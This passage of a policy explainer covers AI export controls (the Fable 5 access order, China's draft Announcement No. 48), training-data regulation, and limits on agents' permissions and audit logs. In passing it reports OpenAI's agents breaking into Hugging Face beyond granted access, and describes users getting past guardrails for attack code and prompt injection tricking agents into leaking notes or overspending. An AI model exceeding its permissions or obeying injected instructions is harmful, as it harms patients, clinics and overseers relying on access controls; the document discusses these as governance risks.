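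Legion LegalTech, which had used Fable 5, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order vacated, and planned to seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). It had dropped its claims by 7 July (Sawicki, 2026), and the court never ruled on whether the order was lawful.

Members of Congress had also asked Commerce what would lead it to restore access, who would decide, and whether other developers could expect similar letters (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). After the settlement, the Center for Data Innovation complained that the government had still published no standard for imposing or lifting such an order. It warned that companies may become less open about vulnerabilities if disclosure can lead to a recall. That risk is serious because this episode began when one company reported a weakness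 in another's product.

### Is using a model over a network an export?

Legion employed developers in Canada. When one of them used Fable 5, only questions and answers crossed the border, not the weights. The order was lawful only if something in that exchange counted as an export of a controlled item.

Section 4817(b)(1) may allow Commerce to control a new technology, and section 744.22(b) allows BIS to require a license for exporting controlled items. But an export license requirement covers the Canadian developer only if answering him is an export, and neither of Lutnick's legal bases settles whether it is.

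BIS had advised three times that similar services did not need export licenses. BIS (2009) put rented computing power outside the regulations and told providers that they need not ask about a customer's nationality. In 2011 BIS decided that a cloud company does not need export licenses for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The closest case came in 2014, when a company asked about software that customers use on a server without downloading it. BIS answered in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) that no export of software takes place.

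American law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily one. A Fable user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that treating a model's answer as a release of the model is "a considerable stretch".

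The House of Representatives also seems to have thought that BIS lacked this power, since in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use.

The government's best argument is that a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. The regulations define technology broadly enough to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled. If a foreign user gets past the guardrails and the model writes working attack code for him, the code may be controlled technology, and the user has plainly received it. Rozenshtein (2026) considers this reading arguable in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. It also gives the government a way to distinguish the earlier BIS opinions. The 2009 opinion concerned customers who ran programs on their own data, on machines whose owner could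 not see what they were doing, whereas a language model supplies knowledge that the customer may not have had. In 2014 BIS found no export of software but left open that there "may be export of technology".

Officials can argue that nobody knows in advance which of a model's answers will contain attack code, so when its filters fail, the government has to block access until the company fixes them. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) describes the government's case similarly, as stopping the possible export first and then deciding the technical merits.

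This argument could support a control on a defined kind of answer. It fits the June order badly, because Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and identified no controlled item that their answers would help someone build or use. The Canadian developers lost Fable even for ordinary work. Answers that the model has not yet written also look like the "potential access" that BIS said was no release. Mayer Brown, a law firm writing on Mondaq (2026), accepts that the public record gives BIS some factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence could use the models. But it found no precedent for requiring a license for every foreigner because of that fear, whatever their country or purpose.

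Commerce could also argue that selling access to a model gives away part of the technology, because a rival can train its own model on the stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. But the regulations already exempt object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work backwards from it to the source code. This close parallel weakens the argument, since it's hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should count for more with a model.

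Sanctions law would not have been a safer basis. The Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia, but the statute behind those sanctions bars controls on "informational materials", and a model's answers may qualify, as Legion argued in its complaint.

Under the available law, the order probably exceeded Commerce's power over ordinary remote users. The government would have a much stronger case for controlling model weights. Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. But if a model stays on its developer's servers, controlling its weights would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees, and the company may need some of them to fix the problem that worries the government.

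Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary classification, so that every developer would know what makes a model a concern. BIS has not done so. With 4E091 gone, the American control list has no entry written for model weights. The November rule attaches its license requirement to chips, so it does not settle whether access is an export. BIS could still send another developer a letter like Anthropic's, and that developer would have no court ruling to rely on.

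### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed in Announcement No. 48 to add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a license. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including agents, chip design and models trained on data that China classifies as important to the state.

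The entry on weights would require a license to export the "core technology" of a large model, which includes its weights, source code and architecture, along with methods for training it and running it efficiently. A model falls under the entry if it meets any one of three tests:

- Its developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten on certain measures at the time of export.

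As of 20 October, no released Chinese model had met the operations threshold, according to ChinaTalk. The largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of that threshold. Four Chinese models met the parameter threshold: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. Chinese developers are short of chips and often build models that use only a small part of their network for each task. Such a model can have very many parameters without an equally large training run, so counting operations understates its power. But developers can also choose a model's size, and ChinaTalk expects that some may stay just under two trillion parameters.

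The ranking test is the least predictable. It covers overall performance, specialised abilities, how often customers around the world use the model, safety and training efficiency. The ministries name no organisation to do the ranking, and a place on a single narrow list might be enough to require a license. Because the test applies at the time of export, a model could need a license in March but not in September if ten better models have appeared by then.

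The Chinese ministries also distinguish between using a model and transferring it. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a developer doesn't need a license for a foreign customer to use a restricted model through an app or a programming interface, or to run a lightweight version on a device. But a Chinese company that installs the model on servers abroad is exporting it, even if it serves the same customers from there. The company might get "automatic authorization", a simplified procedure the ministries have mentioned for Chinese companies that build and run their own data centers abroad.

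Under the Chinese draft, Legion's Canadian developers could have kept their access. The difference arises partly because the two governments had different concerns. ChinaTalk reads the Chinese entry on frontier models mainly as protection for intellectual property, and a customer who only receives answers learns little about how the model works. Lutnick was worried about what users could do with the answers, which keeping the weights in the country does not limit.

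The Chinese license requirement is still a draft. The ministries took comments until 15 November, and Akin described the catalogue changes as a proposal on 20 November. Under a separate rule in force since 16 October, companies must register before they export any of 40 listed technologies, and must also register exports already under way on that date. The rule covers transferring ownership of a technology to a foreign party, licensing a foreign party to use it, and letting a foreign party gain control of technology in China. ChinaTalk links the last of these to Manus, a Chinese agent company that had moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review, and under the new catalogue they could require an export license for such a sale instead.

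The draft is least clear about whether developers would need permission to publish restricted models once the final catalogue takes effect. It exempts AI technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, which gives developers a reason to publish their largest models before then. The ministries list open-source technology among the cases that might get automatic authorization, which would be unnecessary if publishing never needed a license. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. For now, a developer preparing to post a new two-trillion-parameter model has to judge for itself whether it must register first.

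## The case for controlling data

Most training data comes from people who have no dealings with the developer. They wrote the web pages, took the photographs or appear in the records, and copyright and privacy law already give them rights over some of this material. The oldest argument for regulating data is based on those rights, which apply even if the finished model harms nobody.

Data also largely decides what a model can do. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering hardly reduced the models' general abilities, and they stayed poor at the subject even after up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text. Omitting data may therefore protect an open-weight model better than guardrails, which anyone with the weights can train away. But the filtered models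 could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt. Governments also see data as a source of strength. *Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, is a Chinese plan that treats data as a growing bottleneck, especially for robots.

Bad data can hurt particular people. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool after finding that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's", because it had learned from a decade of mostly male applications. Some data is harmless record by record but dangerous in bulk. Location histories from a million phones can show which people work at a missile base, even though each one reveals only one person's habits.

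Existing rules variously require developers to use data of adequate quality, document where it came from, have a legal right to use it, or be careful about which foreign parties receive it.

### Quality

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for the data used to develop high-risk systems. Suppose the software firm that supplies the clinic's booking agent adds a feature that ranks job applicants, and trains it on 50,000 past applications. The firm would have to document where the applications came from, why people submitted them, and how staff labeled and cleaned them. It would also have to look for gaps and for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to correct them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. It must also suit the place where the system is used, so applications from Dutch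 banks may be unsuitable for ranking nurses in Portugal.

Checking for bias can require information that employers should not normally hold, such as applicants' ethnicity. The Act lets providers use such data for this purpose in exceptional cases, with safeguards.

Article 10 covers less if the firm trains nothing and instead instructs an existing language model to rank the applicants. For high-risk systems developed without training, the Act applies the article's standards only to the data used for testing. The firm would have to test on suitable applications, but it would not have to examine the trillions of words from which the model may have acquired its biases. The duties for recruitment systems do not apply until December 2027.

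### Disclosure

Providers of general-purpose models have a different duty, which is already in force. Article 53 requires them to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, even for open-weight models. The Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. Providers report the amount of each type of data in very wide bands, and the top band for text is more than 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words). They then describe their sources, including public datasets, licensed collections, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data that other models produced. They must list the top 10 percent of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took from each. Smaller companies can list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

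The template is a compromise between rights holders, who wanted to know whether a developer had used their work, and developers, who regard their mixture of sources as a trade secret. A large newspaper will probably find its domain on the list, but a novelist with a small website probably won't. Even if her domain were listed, she couldn't tell from it whether the developer had used a copy of her book from a file-sharing site.

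California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, covers generative AI systems offered to Californians and released since 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, whether the data contains copyrighted works or personal information, whether they bought or licensed it, and when they collected it. The law sets no penalty, so enforcement would probably rely on California's general law against unfair business practices.

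Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had argued mostly in generalities and had not shown that its datasets, or its ways of cleaning them, differed from those of its competitors. A developer with a specific secret could therefore bring a stronger case.

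### The right to use data

Under the GDPR, a developer that trains on personal data needs one of six legal grounds. Asking everyone mentioned on billions of web pages for consent is impractical, so developers usually rely on "legitimate interests". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, set out the test in December 2024. The developer must identify a lawful and specific interest, and show that it needs the personal data to pursue that interest and that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. In practice, developers document this assessment, remove obvious identifiers, tell people about their plans and let them object.

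Meta did much of this before it began training on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU in May 2025. A German consumer organization asked a Cologne court to stop the training, but the court refused in urgent proceedings, accepting that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. But an objection form is little use to someone who has no account and appears in a friend's post. Training on health data also requires a special exception, such as explicit consent, so the clinic could not justify selling its patients' notes for training just by arguing that both companies would benefit.

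A 2019 EU directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for automated analysis unless the copyright owner has opted out. For works online, the opt-out has to be machine-readable. Website owners usually opt out through a file called robots.txt, which tells automated visitors which pages they may copy. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these opt-outs. Providers that sign the copyright chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also promise not to get around paywalls.

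Whether a reservation holds up in court can depend on its form. Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sued LAION, a nonprofit that compiles image datasets, for copying one of his pictures. The website offering the picture had banned automated copying in its written terms. A Hamburg appeal court ruled for LAION in December 2025, partly because it was not convinced that software in 2021 could read a ban written in ordinary prose. Authors have to keep up with technical conventions that developers heavily influence, so the opt-out is weaker in practice than it looks in the directive.

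American copyright law has no equivalent opt-out. Courts decide whether training is "fair use", and how a developer got its copies can matter as much as the training. In June 2025 a federal judge held that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, but that fair use did not cover its library of pirated books. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims.

### Sensitive data in bulk

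Since April 2025, a US Justice Department program has restricted which foreign parties may obtain large collections of data about Americans. It covers transfers to "countries of concern", including China, Russia and Iran, and to companies and people tied to them. For most data, the rules apply once the total exchanged between the parties over 12 months reaches a threshold.

| Type of data | Threshold |
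|---|---|
| Human genomes | More than 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as protein profiles | More than 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans | More than 1,000 people |
| Precise location | More than 1,000 devices |
| Health | More than 10,000 people |
| Personal finances | More than 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a device number | More than 100,000 people |

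The program covers data even if the names have been removed or the files encrypted. An American hospital group would break the law if it sold 15,000 patient records to a Beijing company to train a diagnostic model. Hiring a Chinese-owned firm to label the same records would be a "restricted" transaction, allowed only if the group met federal security requirements and arranged for audits. A sale to a French company would require a contract barring the company from reselling the data to a country of concern.

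The program mostly does not regulate models, but one example in the regulations comes close to treating a model as a store of data. In it, a company trains a chatbot on bulk health records, knows that the chatbot can reproduce them, and sells access to its Chinese parent company. The Justice Department counts this as prohibited data brokerage because the parent company could use the chatbot to obtain the records. A model that was trained on the same records but could not disclose them would not raise this problem.

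### Models marked by their data

All these rules mainly concern data that somebody collects, prepares or hands over. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) distinguish seven states of information, from collected to remembered and acted upon, and argue that classical data governance covers only the first. China's draft Announcement No. 48, of 16 October 2026, would go further by controlling models because of the data their developers trained them on. It would ban the export of models that provide services after training on China's "core data", and require a license for those trained on its "important data".

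China's Data Security Law of 2021 defines core data as data that concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Important data is a broader, lower tier. The cyberspace regulator's definition covers information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Government departments and regions compile more specific catalogues for their own fields.

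The restriction on important data has two exceptions, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). One applies if the public can lawfully obtain the data. The other applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1 percent of the data used and three further conditions hold: the data has not substantially improved the ability to develop core technology in its field, the developer has taken the necessary security measures, and the model's answers do not reproduce the data.

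Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains a model for electricity companies on 10 trillion tokens. Four billion of these come from a provincial grid's records of demand and faults, which the authorities classify as important data. A customer in Brazil wants to run the model on its own servers. The company would send the weights to Brazil and keep the grid records in China.

The export could still need a license because, under the draft, the data used to train the model matters even if it never leaves the country. The grid records make up 0.04 percent of the total, below the limit of 0.1 percent (here, 10 billion tokens). But the company presumably included them because they made the model better at grid work. The more the records help the model design new grid technology, the harder it is to meet the first of the three further conditions.

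The percentage also depends on what officials count as the total, so a developer could change it considerably by choosing that total. Suppose the company had instead taken a published model and trained it further on 20 billion tokens, including the same 4 billion. The share would be 20 percent of the company's own training data, but far below 0.1 percent if officials also counted the data used to train the original model.

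If neither exception applied, the company would need a license to send the weights to Brazil. It could avoid the license requirement by serving the customer over a network from China, though the rules on sending important data abroad could still apply to the model's answers. If either exception applied, the company would still have to check its model against the separate tests for training operations, parameters and global ranking. It already has to decide whether its model is listed, because the interim registration duty also covers the training-data entries. The Commerce Ministry leaves that decision to exporters, according to its answers in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

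If the grid records had been core data, the company could not have applied for a license. The National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) notes that the draft's easier routes would not be available for prohibited technology. The ministry's assurance about remote access also mentions only models in the restricted class, so a developer could not safely assume that foreigners may use a core-data model hosted in China. However, according to Akin, the exemption for technology that is already public applies to every AI entry, so a core-data model that someone had already published would apparently be exempt from the ban.

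ChinaTalk groups the training-data entries with the draft's state-security controls, separately from those that mainly protect intellectual property. A security purpose explains why the data could matter even if a model never repeats it. The model might reveal a weakness in the grid by reasoning from what it learned. The American chatbot example would not cover that risk. The drawback is that a model can need a license because of the data it was trained on, even if it behaves exactly like one trained on other data.

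Another Chinese agency is more relaxed about how training data affects a model. On 26 November the National Data Administration published draft guidance, which ITHome's *国家数据局：建立人工智能企业输出的风险防控机制，支持和鼓励为数据付费* reproduces. It would let a company train on data bought under a contract that did not mention training, as long as the company broke no law and infringed nobody's rights. If the data later turned out to be non-compliant, the company would be legally liable but could still keep rights in the model, as far as the law allowed. This is compatible with the other draft, which concerns where a model may go rather than who benefits from it, so a company could hold rights in a model that it may not export.

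### Compliance so far

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, so a missing summary for an older model may be lawful.

Disclosure was getting worse before those powers took effect. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates leading developers out of 100 on what they publish, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The index covers far more than the EU's template requires, so a low score does not mean a company broke the law. OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements under California's AB 2013 are short and mostly describe categories of data, such as public web pages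 and licensed data, without naming individual datasets.

On 6 December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of China's police ministry reported that more than 60 percent of the companies it had inspected that year had problems with the sourcing, labeling or use of training data, according to Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms* (2026). One leading developer left its suppliers to check and train the people who labeled its data, and did not oversee them. The 60 percent figure combines different faults, so it does not show how many companies obtained data illegally.

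The inspectors also found that many companies building products on another firm's model thought the model's developer was responsible for compliance. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*, the bureau rejected this because a company that offers a service to the public has its own duties. It advised companies to record where data came from and how they used it, and warned that a policy they cannot prove they followed may count as evidence against them.

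### Whether anyone can check

The main objection to regulating data is that outsiders cannot see what went into a training set. A developer that omits a pirated archive from its summary looks the same as one that never used it. Under the AI Act's preamble, the Commission's AI Office should not check training data work by work for copyright compliance. The Chinese share test has the same weakness, because an official who receives a file of weights cannot tell from it whether the share was 0.04 percent or 0.4 percent.

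Defenders of data rules reply that some people can inspect a developer's data. Authorities supervising high-risk systems under the AI Act can demand full access to the training, validation and test data. A 2024 Chinese technical standard calls for developers to have people check a random sample of at least 4,000 items, of which at least 96 percent must pass, and an inspector could repeat that check. In lawsuits, courts can order developers to open their files, and the authors' lawsuit against Anthropic revealed that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. Employees know what their company collected and can report it. These checks depend on someone having grounds to investigate, and they work best for large sources that leave purchase records, download logs and witnesses.

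Tests on the finished model are a weaker way to find out what data it was trained on. Membership inference looks for signs that a model was trained on a particular text, such as unusual confidence in predicting each next word. Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that such attacks on large language models mostly did little better than guessing, because the models are trained on most texts only a few times and ordinary phrases appear in many texts.

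Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a more demanding check in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer gives a trusted inspector the training data, the code and copies of the weights saved at intervals. The inspector reruns selected stretches of training to see whether they lead from one saved copy to the next, and tests whether each copy has memorized the data that the developer says it had just processed. This could expose a developer that invented much of its training record. However, the check requires the developer to hand over what it most wants to keep secret, and a small amount of undeclared data, such as four billion tokens of grid records among 10 trillion, could still go undetected.

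## The case for limiting agents' permissions and requiring audit logs

Rules on chips, weights and data mostly apply before anyone uses a model, whereas a rule on permissions can apply for as long as an agent runs. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the website software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that whoever controlled the relevant choice should be responsible for the harm. He would therefore make the firms that build agents responsible for permissions and deployment, and would block the release of a model only in extreme cases.

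The case for limiting an agent's permissions is that it needs both ability and authority to do harm. The model behind a clinic's agent could write a convincing letter to any patient, but it can't send one without access to the clinic's messaging account. The office manager who granted that access can withdraw it within minutes, but nobody at the clinic can make the model less capable.

The argument is weaker for models that are very good at finding software flaws. They may get past the systems that enforce permissions and gain access that nobody granted, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Still, a booking agent is much more likely to misuse access it was given, by mistake or because someone tricked it, than to break into a system.

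Logs matter because the person who delegates a task usually can't watch the agent do it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, compares this to the problem of hiring someone to act for you. The agent has information its user lacks, has to use discretion, and may serve its developer's aims instead of the user's. According to *Governance & Regulation*, an online survey of the field, Kolt thinks the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, work badly on software that makes decisions very quickly and in ways that are hard to interpret. He wants agents' actions to be visible and somebody to be liable for the harm they cause. The clinic's staff can't follow 300 messages a day, but if there is a record, they, the bank or a regulator can check it afterwards.

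### What the clinic has to decide

If a clinic's AI agent writes to patients from the same account as the receptionist, and a patient receives someone else's test results, the account's history won't show which of them sent the message. Giving the agent its own identity would make the sender clear, and the office manager could switch off the agent without locking out the receptionist.

Other organisations also need to know that the agent acts for the clinic. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked credentials. The first identifies the person, the second identifies the agent, and the third, a delegation token, records what the person has authorised the agent to do. The proposal extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. The bank could check all three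 credentials before making a payment. If the agent handed the invoice to a second agent for bookkeeping, the second would need a token that traces back to the office manager and grants no more permissions than the first agent had.

The clinic then has to decide what the agent may access. The agent needs to see free slots and change bookings to move appointments, but it doesn't need consultation notes. Darapaneni and colleagues divide an agent's authority into the data it may read, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may call and the actions it may take. Traditional access control covers only the data. The distinction matters because permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent that can read the notes and also write to strangers can leak the notes, for example by following instructions in a fraudster's email, an attack known as prompt injection.

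Access should also expire. If the agent's credential for the calendar lasts an hour, a thief who copies it has at most an hour to use it. The software can renew the credential for as long as the clinic's authorisation lasts, so staff needn't do anything.

The clinic limits each payment to 200 euros. That limit alone is weak, because an agent could make 50 payments of 199 euros and spend 9,950 euros without anyone's approval. A daily total of 500 euros and a list of approved payees would close most of this gap. The bank or the agent program has to enforce these limits. Instructing the model not to overspend isn't enough, because the model may misread the instruction or a fraudster may trick it into ignoring it.

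Some actions need a person's approval, however small they are, because they are hard or impossible to undo. An appointment can be moved back, but a test result sent to a stranger can't be made private again, and money sent to a fraudster is hard to recover. The person approving a payment should see the actual payee, account number and amount, because the model's summary of them could be wrong. EU payment law already works this way. When a customer has to confirm an online payment, the bank must generate a code that becomes invalid if the amount or payee changes. However, banks may skip this check for some payments, including small ones and those to payees the customer has marked as trusted, which are the payments people are most likely to leave to an agent.

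Finally, the clinic must be able to revoke the agent's access. This can be difficult because some services accept any unexpired credential without checking whether the clinic has cancelled it, so an agent could keep changing bookings until its credential expires. Short-lived credentials reduce this delay. Revocation must also cover any agents to which the first one passed work, and any payments it has scheduled but not yet made.

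### Who asks for these limits

Singapore has the most developed government guidance on these points. Its technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched a framework for agents in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. Four months later, IMDA published version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). According to Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, the framework advises organisations to manage risk by choosing suitable tasks for agents, limiting the agents' access to tools and systems from the start, and setting up a robust system of identities and permissions. The new version adds examples of how companies have done so.

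Singapore's framework is voluntary. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* says that it covers both organisations that build their own agents and those that deploy other firms' agents, and that both remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A Singaporean clinic would break no rule by ignoring the framework, but a patient's lawyer might cite it as evidence of what a careful clinic would have done.

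In the United States, the work is at an earlier stage. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the standards agency NIST, took comments until 2 April 2026 on a concept paper about agent identity and authorization. Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity, authorization standards* describes a possible project to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents. The law firm Pillsbury notes that such work isn't binding but often influences what supervisors expect and government buyers require. Using existing standards seems sensible, since banks and hospitals already use them for staff accounts.

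*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposes identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring and activity logs, and warns that all three could harm privacy and concentrate power. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt et al., 2024) suggests that an identifier could also give access to information about the system, such as its past incidents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) adds ways to undo an agent's actions. If these were reliable, people would need to approve fewer steps in advance.

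The EU has no binding rule specifically for agents' permissions, and the European Commission's interpretation of how the AI Act covers agents is still preliminary. But two existing EU laws require some of the same safeguards. Article 25 of the GDPR, which is in force, requires the clinic to limit personal data, and access to it, by default to what each purpose requires. Letting the booking agent read every patient's notes would probably break that rule. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a person can oversee them, override their output and stop them. This requirement applies to listed uses such as recruitment from December 2027.

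Outside such cases, customers and software firms settle permissions between themselves. *Governance & Regulation* describes deployers as deciding alone about an agent's tools, with no outside oversight or duty to disclose their decisions. This is overstated for an agent that handles personal data in the EU, but roughly accurate for one that only spends its user's money.

### Permission to enter someone else's website

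The clinic might also tell the agent to order supplies from an online shop where the clinic has a customer account. The clinic permits this, but the shop may not want agents on its site. American courts are now deciding whose permission counts.

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. In a letter of October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately keeping Amazon from recognising the assistant, and of putting customers' data at risk by claiming broad rights to collect passwords and payment details. Amazon sued the next month under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law, both of which cover access to a computer without authorization.

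In March 2026 a federal district judge temporarily barred an AI assistant from customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. She held that Amazon had not authorised the access and that it didn't matter whether the customers had, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). She had a precedent in an earlier case, in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held Power Ventures liable for entering Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop, although the account holders had agreed.

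The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August 2026. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's central reasoning that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Because the customer uses the tool, the court reasoned, the customer accessed Amazon's computers and Perplexity probably did not. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges for using an agent. The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling as legally and technically correct.

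The court decided only what "access" means in the hacking statutes, on the facts before it. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs) and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the decision as the first by a federal appeals court on agents and hacking law.

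Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling weakened website owners' power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), which also quotes Judge Milan Smith's earlier opinion that a ban "would impair consumer choice".

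Amazon then relied more on contract law. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's new personal agent, and showing its users a notice that using an unauthorised agent breaks the conditions they had accepted. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint a day later, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. On 1 December Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that a judge had dismissed some of the amended claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. The ruling did not decide whether Perplexity broke the law.

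For now, in the states the Ninth Circuit covers, a customer's permission will probably protect a company like Perplexity from a hacking claim, but it doesn't oblige the website to let the agent in. The customer agreed to the website's terms, so a clinic whose agent ignored them could lose its account or face a claim for breach of contract. The software firm's position is less certain, because the appeals court reasoned that customers reached Amazon through their own computers, whereas the clinic's agent runs on the software firm's server. Eric Goldman, who edits the blog on which McCarthy wrote, thinks the opinion encourages courts to look closely at what a provider does for its users, and that at some undefined point the provider, rather than the user, becomes the one who acts.

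The dispute also complicates the case for agent identities. Amazon complains partly that Comet and Muse don't identify themselves. If they did, Amazon could spot a malfunctioning agent and contact whoever was responsible for it, but it could also shut out every shopping assistant that competes with its own store. A law requiring agents to identify themselves would therefore strengthen large websites considerably, unless it also limited their reasons for refusing agents entry.

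### Logs under the AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and significant changes to the system, and monitor it after its release. The Act says little about what each entry must contain, except for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a list. These must record at least when each use started and ended, which database they searched, the input that produced a match and who verified the result.

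Providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26) must each keep the logs under their own control for a period suited to the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. If the clinic's agent ranked job applicants and the software firm held all the logs on its server, the firm would have to keep them and the clinic might have nothing to keep. The clinic's contract should therefore entitle it to a copy of the logs, so that it doesn't have to depend on the firm's records in a dispute with the firm.

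These duties depend on what a system is used for, not on whether it is an agent. Software that scores job applicants must keep logs once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, even if it takes no action of its own. The clinic's current agent can write to patients and spend money, but it has no logging duty under Article 12 because booking appointments and paying invoices are not high-risk uses. This approach made sense for the drafters, who were mainly concerned with decisions about people's jobs, credit and access to services, but it fits agents poorly because the damage an agent can do depends heavily on its permissions. A future amendment could extend the logging duty to any system that can make payments or change records without a person's approval.

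The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are working with their international counterparts on a logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, to fill in the detail. Standards are voluntary, but if the Commission publishes a reference to this one in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow it will be presumed to comply with Article 12. Until then, each provider has to judge for itself which events are relevant.

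Some industries have required detailed records for much longer.

| Rule | Who keeps the records | What they keep | Minimum period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic event logs | Six months | Adopted; applies to listed uses from 2 December 2027 |
| EU financial markets regulation (MiFIR) | Investment firms | Data on all orders and transactions | Five years | In force |
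| US Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 17a-4 | Brokers and dealers | Many kinds of business record, including orders | Three or six years for most | In force |
| US health privacy law (HIPAA), security rule | Health providers, insurers and their contractors | Activity in systems that hold electronic patient information | None specific to logs | In force |

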